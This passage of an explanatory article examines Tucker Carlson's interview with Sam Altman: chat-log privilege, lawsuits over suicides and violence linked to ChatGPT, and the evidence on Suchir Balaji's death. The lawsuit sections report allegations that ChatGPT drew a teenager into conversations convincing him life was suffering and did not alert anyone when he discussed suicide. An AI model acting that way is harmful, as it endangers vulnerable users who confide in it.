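Altman told Carlson that, as he understood it, OpenAI gives out users' information only under subpoena, and he promised to check. Opponents in private lawsuits can also get it. In January 2026 a federal judge ordered OpenAI to give copyright plaintiffs a sample of 20 million anonymised conversations, according to Edelson PC (2026). That April a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to give a man's chat logs to lawyers for his ex-girlfriend, who feared he would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her (Bloomberg Government, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*).

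AI privilege would make orders like these harder to obtain. That would help users who have confided in ChatGPT, but it would help OpenAI too, because its opponents in court use chat logs as evidence. It could also block families like the Raines, unless the right to waive the privilege passed to them when the user died.

Altman wants ChatGPT conversations to have a doctor's confidentiality, but he also proposes calling parents or the police. Legally, the two can coexist. Privilege limits what a court can force someone to reveal, and therapists, who have it, may still warn others when a patient is dangerous. The practical conflict is harder to resolve because OpenAI cannot identify a suicidal teenager without scanning conversations, and it cannot check the software's judgment without letting a person read some of them. The more often OpenAI intervenes, the less private ChatGPT is, and some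 users may stop talking about suicide if they expect the police to come.

Altman asked for the kind of privilege professionals have, but he did not mention the obligations they also have. Many therapists, for example, must act when a patient makes a serious threat against someone. OpenAI has argued in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

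OpenAI had faced a decision like this in June 2025, three months before the interview, when its monitoring flagged the account of a user in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, for gun violence. OpenAI closed the account but did not tell the police, and in February 2026 the user killed eight people. Edelson PC, which represents some of the families, alleges that OpenAI's leaders overruled a safety team that wanted to alert the Canadian police. OpenAI said the activity had not met its threshold, which required a credible or imminent plan. It later changed its rules on notifying police, and Altman apologised.

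His proposal does not appear to have become law. In February 2026 a federal judge in Manhattan ruled that a criminal defendant's exchanges with Anthropic's chatbot Claude were not privileged, even though he had used it to prepare his defence. Legislators have shown more interest in making companies intervene. A California law in force since January 2026 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts.

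### The lawsuits of 2026

*Raine* was the first suit of its kind against OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). A family had already sued Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots. The judge in that case let most of the claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output.

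Much in the San Francisco cases now depends on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The maker of a defective product can be liable for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. If ChatGPT is a service, as OpenAI argues, the families would have to rely on claims such as negligence and show that the company was careless. Courts have usually, but not consistently, treated software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article in a University of Minnesota law journal. The National Law Review contrasts a California court that found Facebook closer to a service with a federal court that examined social media platforms feature by feature. The federal court's approach would suit the families better, because they object to particular features, such as the chatbot's memory and flattery.

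In a separate case, a federal judge let a lawsuit against OpenAI over a murder-suicide go ahead alongside a similar one in state court, without deciding whether the company was at fault, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*.

States are suing OpenAI on different grounds from the families. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued the company on 14 October 2026. Florida had sued in June. The eight mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. They also say it collected children's data without proper consent. The first accusation may be easier to prove than the families' claims, because it depends more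 on what OpenAI said and knew than on what caused a particular death.

On the same day, the father of Mathias Habib filed one of several new private suits. Mathias, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. According to Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, he had no history of mental illness, and ChatGPT drew him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. Focal News reports a further allegation that when he talked about suicide that March, ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. OpenAI has not been found liable for his death, but he died seven months after Altman committed the company to contacting parents and, if necessary, the authorities. His father said the family had never worried about him using ChatGPT.

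## What does the evidence show about Suchir Balaji's death, and how did the press report the exchange?

The San Francisco police agreed with the medical examiner that Suchir Balaji died by suicide, and no public evidence ties Altman or OpenAI to his death. Carlson nonetheless told Altman that Balaji was "definitely murdered". He raised the death after a question about copyright, the subject of Balaji's public complaint about OpenAI.

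### Balaji's argument, and Altman's answers on copyright

Balaji joined OpenAI out of college and stayed for almost four years, helping gather the data for GPT-4, one of the models behind ChatGPT. He left in August 2024, aged 25. In *An OpenAI whistleblower was found dead in his apartment*, Garfinkle and Schwartz (2025) report that friends had watched him slowly lose faith in the company, which he thought cared too much about selling software and too little about research. They did not remember him complaining about copyright. On 23 October 2024, *The New York Times* published his claim that OpenAI was breaking copyright law, and he set out the argument in an essay on his website.

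The essay is about fair use. American courts decide whether copying a work without permission is fair by weighing four factors: the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much of it was copied, and the effect on its market. Balaji (2024) concluded that none of the four seemed to favour ChatGPT, and added that much the same argument would apply to many other generative AI products. He thought the purpose and the market effect usually mattered most. He cited a study of the market effect which found that traffic to Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, fell by about 12 percent after ChatGPT came out. He admitted that the effect would vary a lot by source, and that nobody could measure it directly because ChatGPT's training data is not public.

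One lawyer, speaking anonymously to Garfinkle and Schwartz, said the analysis "misunderstands the law in some fundamental ways". Another, Bradley Hulbert, thought it read like the work of a very smart non-lawyer who had studied the subject without fully understanding it. The fall in Stack Overflow's traffic shows competition but doesn't show that the copying caused it, since programmers might have moved to a chatbot even if OpenAI had paid for every page it trained on.

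Judges have since disagreed about how much that kind of competition matters. In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled for AI companies on fair use. William Alsup, in a case against Anthropic, held that copyright does not protect authors from a wave of competing works. Vince Chhabria, in a case against Meta, thought such a wave could often make unlicensed training illegal, but ruled for Meta largely because the authors had brought too little evidence of it. Balaji's market argument is much closer to Chhabria's view. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a federal appeals court rejected a fair-use defence from ROSS Intelligence, but distinguished the company's legal search tool, which was trained on a rival's case summaries, from generative AI.

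The suits against OpenAI have not settled the question either. A judge refused in March 2025 to dismiss the *Times*' main copyright claims, according to *Suchir Balaji and the cost of being an OpenAI whistleblower*, a post by WeMoral, which sells whistleblowing software. The combined cases that authors and news publishers brought against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November 2026, according to Authors Alliance's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*.

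Altman told Carlson that a model should be able to learn from people's writing, as a person can, but should not plagiarise it. When Carlson asked about copyrighted work that OpenAI had not paid for, Altman spoke about publicly available information, then switched to what ChatGPT will produce. He said the company is so cautious that users complain when ChatGPT won't show them a song they believe is out of copyright.

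This answer avoided the question. A newspaper article that anyone can open online is publicly available and still under copyright, so a direct answer would have been yes, with the defence that the law did not require payment. Caution about ChatGPT's output doesn't address Balaji's market argument either, because a programmer who gets a working answer from ChatGPT has less reason to visit Stack Overflow, even if the answer repeats none of the site's sentences.

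Although many people call Balaji a whistleblower, Garfinkle and Schwartz point out that he disclosed no new inside information. That bears on the theory that somebody killed him to keep him quiet, as does the fact that his argument was already in a national newspaper and the lawsuit has continued without him. On 18 November 2024 the *Times*' lawyers named him as one of several people who might have relevant documents, but Hulbert expected his testimony mostly to make the case more vivid for a jury. He could still have known something he had not yet made public.

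### What the two men said about his death

In The Singju Post's transcript, neither man says Balaji's name. Carlson introduced him as a programmer who had accused OpenAI of stealing people's work and then "wound up murdered". Altman replied that Balaji had killed himself. He called him a friend, though not a close one, and said the death had shaken him and he had tried to read everything about it.

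Carlson asked why it looked like a suicide. Altman mentioned that Balaji had bought the gun himself, said he had read the whole medical record, and asked Carlson whether it didn't look like one to him. Carlson said no and listed his reasons: signs of a struggle, cut surveillance-camera wires, blood in multiple rooms, no note, and nothing in Balaji's behaviour to suggest he was suicidal. Balaji had just come back from a holiday with friends and ordered takeaway.

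Carlson then told Altman, "his mother claims he was murdered on your orders." Altman asked twice whether Carlson believed that. Carlson said it was worth looking into, and that if Balaji had been a friend, he would have expected Altman to want to speak to Balaji's mother. Altman said he had offered and she had declined.

When Altman began to say that he had not done many interviews where he'd been accused of something, Carlson interrupted, "I'm not accusing you at all," and repeated this several times. Carlson never said Altman ordered a killing. He stated as his own view that Balaji was murdered, and attributed the charge against Altman to Balaji's mother, Poornima Ramarao. But he also supplied a motive by saying that nobody should dismiss the matter when a man accuses a company of crimes and "then is found killed". Altman told him that it sounded like an accusation, and Carlson agreed.

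Shortly after the death, Ramarao told reporters that she wasn't "pointing fingers" at OpenAI, according to Garfinkle and Schwartz. If Carlson relayed her view accurately, she had come to blame the company by the time he spoke to Altman.

Altman then admitted that the death had sounded very suspicious when he first heard about it, and that after the first information came out he had thought it didn't look like a suicide. Carlson took this as proof that he was not being crazy. Altman said the forensic findings in a second, more detailed report, and its account of what had probably happened in the room, had changed his mind. He may have meant the material the city released in February 2025, although the medical examiner's report does not reconstruct Balaji's movements. Carlson said he had read the latest report too and it made no sense to him.

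Altman also objected that Balaji's memory and his family deserved more respect than he was hearing in the conversation. Carlson answered that he was asking on the family's behalf. Altman ended by saying that in the family's place he would want answers too, and would probably not be satisfied with any.

### Carlson's claims and the record

On 14 February 2025, the city released the San Francisco Office of the Chief Medical Examiner's *Cause and Manner of Death Report* and a four-page letter from the same office and the police, responding to a lawsuit by Balaji's parents. *San Francisco police officially rule OpenAI whistleblower Suchir Balaji’s death a suicide* (Schwartz and Garfinkle, 2025) reports that the examiner found no evidence for any cause other than suicide and that the police found too little evidence to call the death a homicide.

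Altman and Carlson could have read both documents before they met, but the San Francisco Standard, a local news outlet, did not publish its review of the case until January 2026. Its reporters compared police body-camera footage and the building's entry records with the reports of the family's experts. Hoodline's *New Evidence Rattles OpenAI Whistleblower Death Story In San Francisco* (2026), a partly AI-written summary, says they found that the footage and records did not support many of the family's main claims.

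| Carlson's claim | Evidence on it |
|---|---|
| There were signs of a struggle | The medical examiner's investigator found no forced entry and no disturbance in the flat |
| There was blood in several rooms | Not addressed in the medical examiner's report; the Standard found it largely confined to the bathroom, according to Hoodline |
| Someone had cut the camera wires | Not addressed in the medical examiner's report; police did have camera footage, and said it showed nobody else entering |
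| Balaji had shown no sign of distress | His mother told the medical examiner's office that he had been under significant stress, but had never, to her knowledge, expressed suicidal thoughts |
| The city refused to investigate | The medical examiner and the police both investigated, and the police closed the case in February 2025 |

The strongest evidence for the official finding of suicide concerns who could have entered the flat. It had one door, and the people who found Balaji had to get past a locked deadbolt. Someone with a key can usually lock a deadbolt from outside, but the police also checked video and electronic key records and found no sign of another visitor in the period when he died, according to PetaPixel's *OpenAI Whistleblower’s Death Ruled a Suicide by Autopsy Report* (2025). A murderer would have had to get in and out without appearing in any of these records, and leave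 the door locked. The gun was Balaji's, and forensic tests linked it to the death.

The claim about the wires remains unresolved, because someone may have cut a wire somewhere in the building and some footage does not prove that every camera worked. The footage does mean that the police were not relying only on the locked door. Carlson also said there was a wig that wasn't Balaji's, but the medical examiner's report contains no mention of one. Futurism reported that the family was having a hair sample from the flat tested.

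Carlson was partly right about distress. Two friends who had been on Balaji's last trip told Garfinkle and Schwartz that they had noticed nothing wrong and that he had been planning another trip, to Alaska. But his mother described him to the medical examiner's office as stressed. He had quit his job and was looking for a new one. According to WeMoral, the Standard also reported a history of depression, which Hoodline's summary does not mention. Normal behaviour in front of friends and a takeaway order are weak evidence against suicide. So is the lack of a note, since most people who die by suicide don't leave one.

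The last claim in the table is wrong, though the city gave the family reasons to distrust city officials. Ramarao's lawyers say that 40 minutes after the authorities found her son's body, an official told her he had killed himself, and that nobody asked her any questions about him. The second allegation is hard to reconcile with the statement about stress in the medical examiner's report, unless she volunteered it. One of Balaji's friends said the police never called. The examiner carried out only a partial autopsy, and the city withheld the findings for eleven weeks, until after the parents had sued. During that wait, KQED reported that Ramarao had concluded from the lack of a report that there had been no investigation.

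Carlson also told Altman that he had alerted Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, and that "nothing ever happened". Khanna did call publicly for "a full and transparent investigation" on the day Carlson's interview with Ramarao came out, according to The Star's *OpenAI whistleblower’s death fuels ‘conspiracy theory’ boosted by Elon Musk, Tucker Carlson* (2025). It is unknown whether the FBI ever acted on such calls; the bureau would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

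### The parents' case

Ramarao and her husband, Balaji Ramamurthy, have paid for a good deal of expert work, including a private autopsy they commissioned in December 2024 from Joseph Cohen, a forensic pathologist. According to their lawsuit, Cohen judged some of the physical findings uncommon in suicides and noted an injury that the city's examiner did not report. His findings are their strongest evidence because he examined the body himself. But WeMoral reports that the family's lawyer said the autopsy raised questions and did not call it proof of murder.

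A second expert, Dinesh Rao, never visited the flat and worked from photographs that Ramarao sent to India. He asked whether the police had taken fingerprints, and thought the blood patterns and some hair looked inconsistent with suicide. Ramarao has commissioned at least six forensic reports, according to American Kahani. She has not been able to share some of the findings publicly, so they are hard for outsiders to assess, though the Standard obtained several of the family's reports for its review.

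In NewsNation's *Family of dead AI whistleblower Suchir Balaji speaks out*, Balaji's parents say that professionals killed him because he was about to reveal something illegal in the AI industry, a motive that goes beyond copyright. Ramarao says Balaji wrote in his journal that he was "a credible threat" because of the *Times*. If the entry is genuine, it shows that he thought he could damage OpenAI, but not that anyone at the company planned to harm him.

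Balaji's parents have brought two suits over his death, neither against Altman or OpenAI. In the first, filed on 31 January 2025, they accused San Francisco of breaking public-records law by refusing their requests for information, according to KTVU's *Parents of OpenAI whistleblower sue San Francisco over son's unexpected death*. The city's letter and report followed two weeks later. The parents' lawyer, Kevin Rooney, told India Currents that he disagreed with the conclusions and considered the investigation "far from complete". The police said they would reopen the investigation only if they had grounds for a criminal charge.

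Balaji's parents filed the second suit on 22 September 2025, twelve days after the Altman interview, against the owner and manager of his building. According to WeMoral, the parents say the property manager first showed them footage from the garage and later said the cameras were not working. They also say the company gave them two days of footage when they had asked for seven. The missing days matter to them because nobody knows exactly when Balaji died. He last texted his mother on Friday 22 November 2024, and the police found him the following Tuesday. In April 2026 a San Francisco judge found flaws in six of the suit's nine claims but let the parents amend them.

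Balaji's parents were still campaigning in May 2026, when they spoke to a San Francisco television station. *Parents of OpenAI whistleblower intensify dispute over suicide ruling* (Wang, 2026) reports that they had hired a former FBI agent and started a foundation in their son's name, and that they planned to lobby in Washington for better protection of whistleblowers and witnesses. They had also gone to the trial of Musk's suit against OpenAI, partly to support him and partly to draw attention to their son's case.

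Ramarao said her main aim was to prove that her son's death was a homicide. The couple's immediate goal is to have the medical examiner change the ruling from suicide to undetermined, the category for deaths where the evidence doesn't clearly favour one explanation. That would require doubt about the suicide finding, but not proof of a killing. They said new details had emerged that month, including some about ballistics, but the ruling still stood. To get it changed, they would need to account for both the entry records and the autopsy.

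### Musk and the press

Musk offered no evidence for his post that Balaji "was murdered". He had been encouraging the theory for months. In December 2024 he answered a post by Ramarao with "This doesn't seem like a suicide". In January 2025 he shared a clip from Carlson's interview with her with his 213 million followers, along with the claim that Balaji had been murdered. Nolan Higdon, who studies propaganda at California State University, East Bay, told The Star that the theory was baseless but fascinating because it attracted people from across the political spectrum.

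In Fortune's *Elon Musk escalates feud with Sam Altman by reviving baseless conspiracy theory*, Lichtenberg and Roytburg (2025) focused on Musk's post, compared it with the official findings, and explained why Balaji's family disputed those findings. They were right about the weight of the evidence, but their account of the conversation is less reliable. They quote Altman as saying he had rarely been "accused of murder" in an interview, but in The Singju Post's transcript Carlson interrupts him before he says "murder". Fortune disclosed that it had used generative AI for the first draft and that an editor had checked the facts.

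The article also leaves out Altman's admission that he had at first found the death suspicious, so he comes across as a chief executive defending the official line against a conspiracy theorist. In the transcript, Altman says he shared some of Carlson's doubts until a later report resolved them. This made his position more persuasive, since it gave Carlson specific evidence to dispute. Carlson went back to the wires, the blood and the wig, and never explained what was wrong with the report.

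Gizmodo's headline was *Tucker Carlson and Sam Altman Get Dark*. Pirate Wires said the exchange had overshadowed a better conversation about morality and AI. The exchange was a small part of the hour, but Carlson advertised it in the interview's title.
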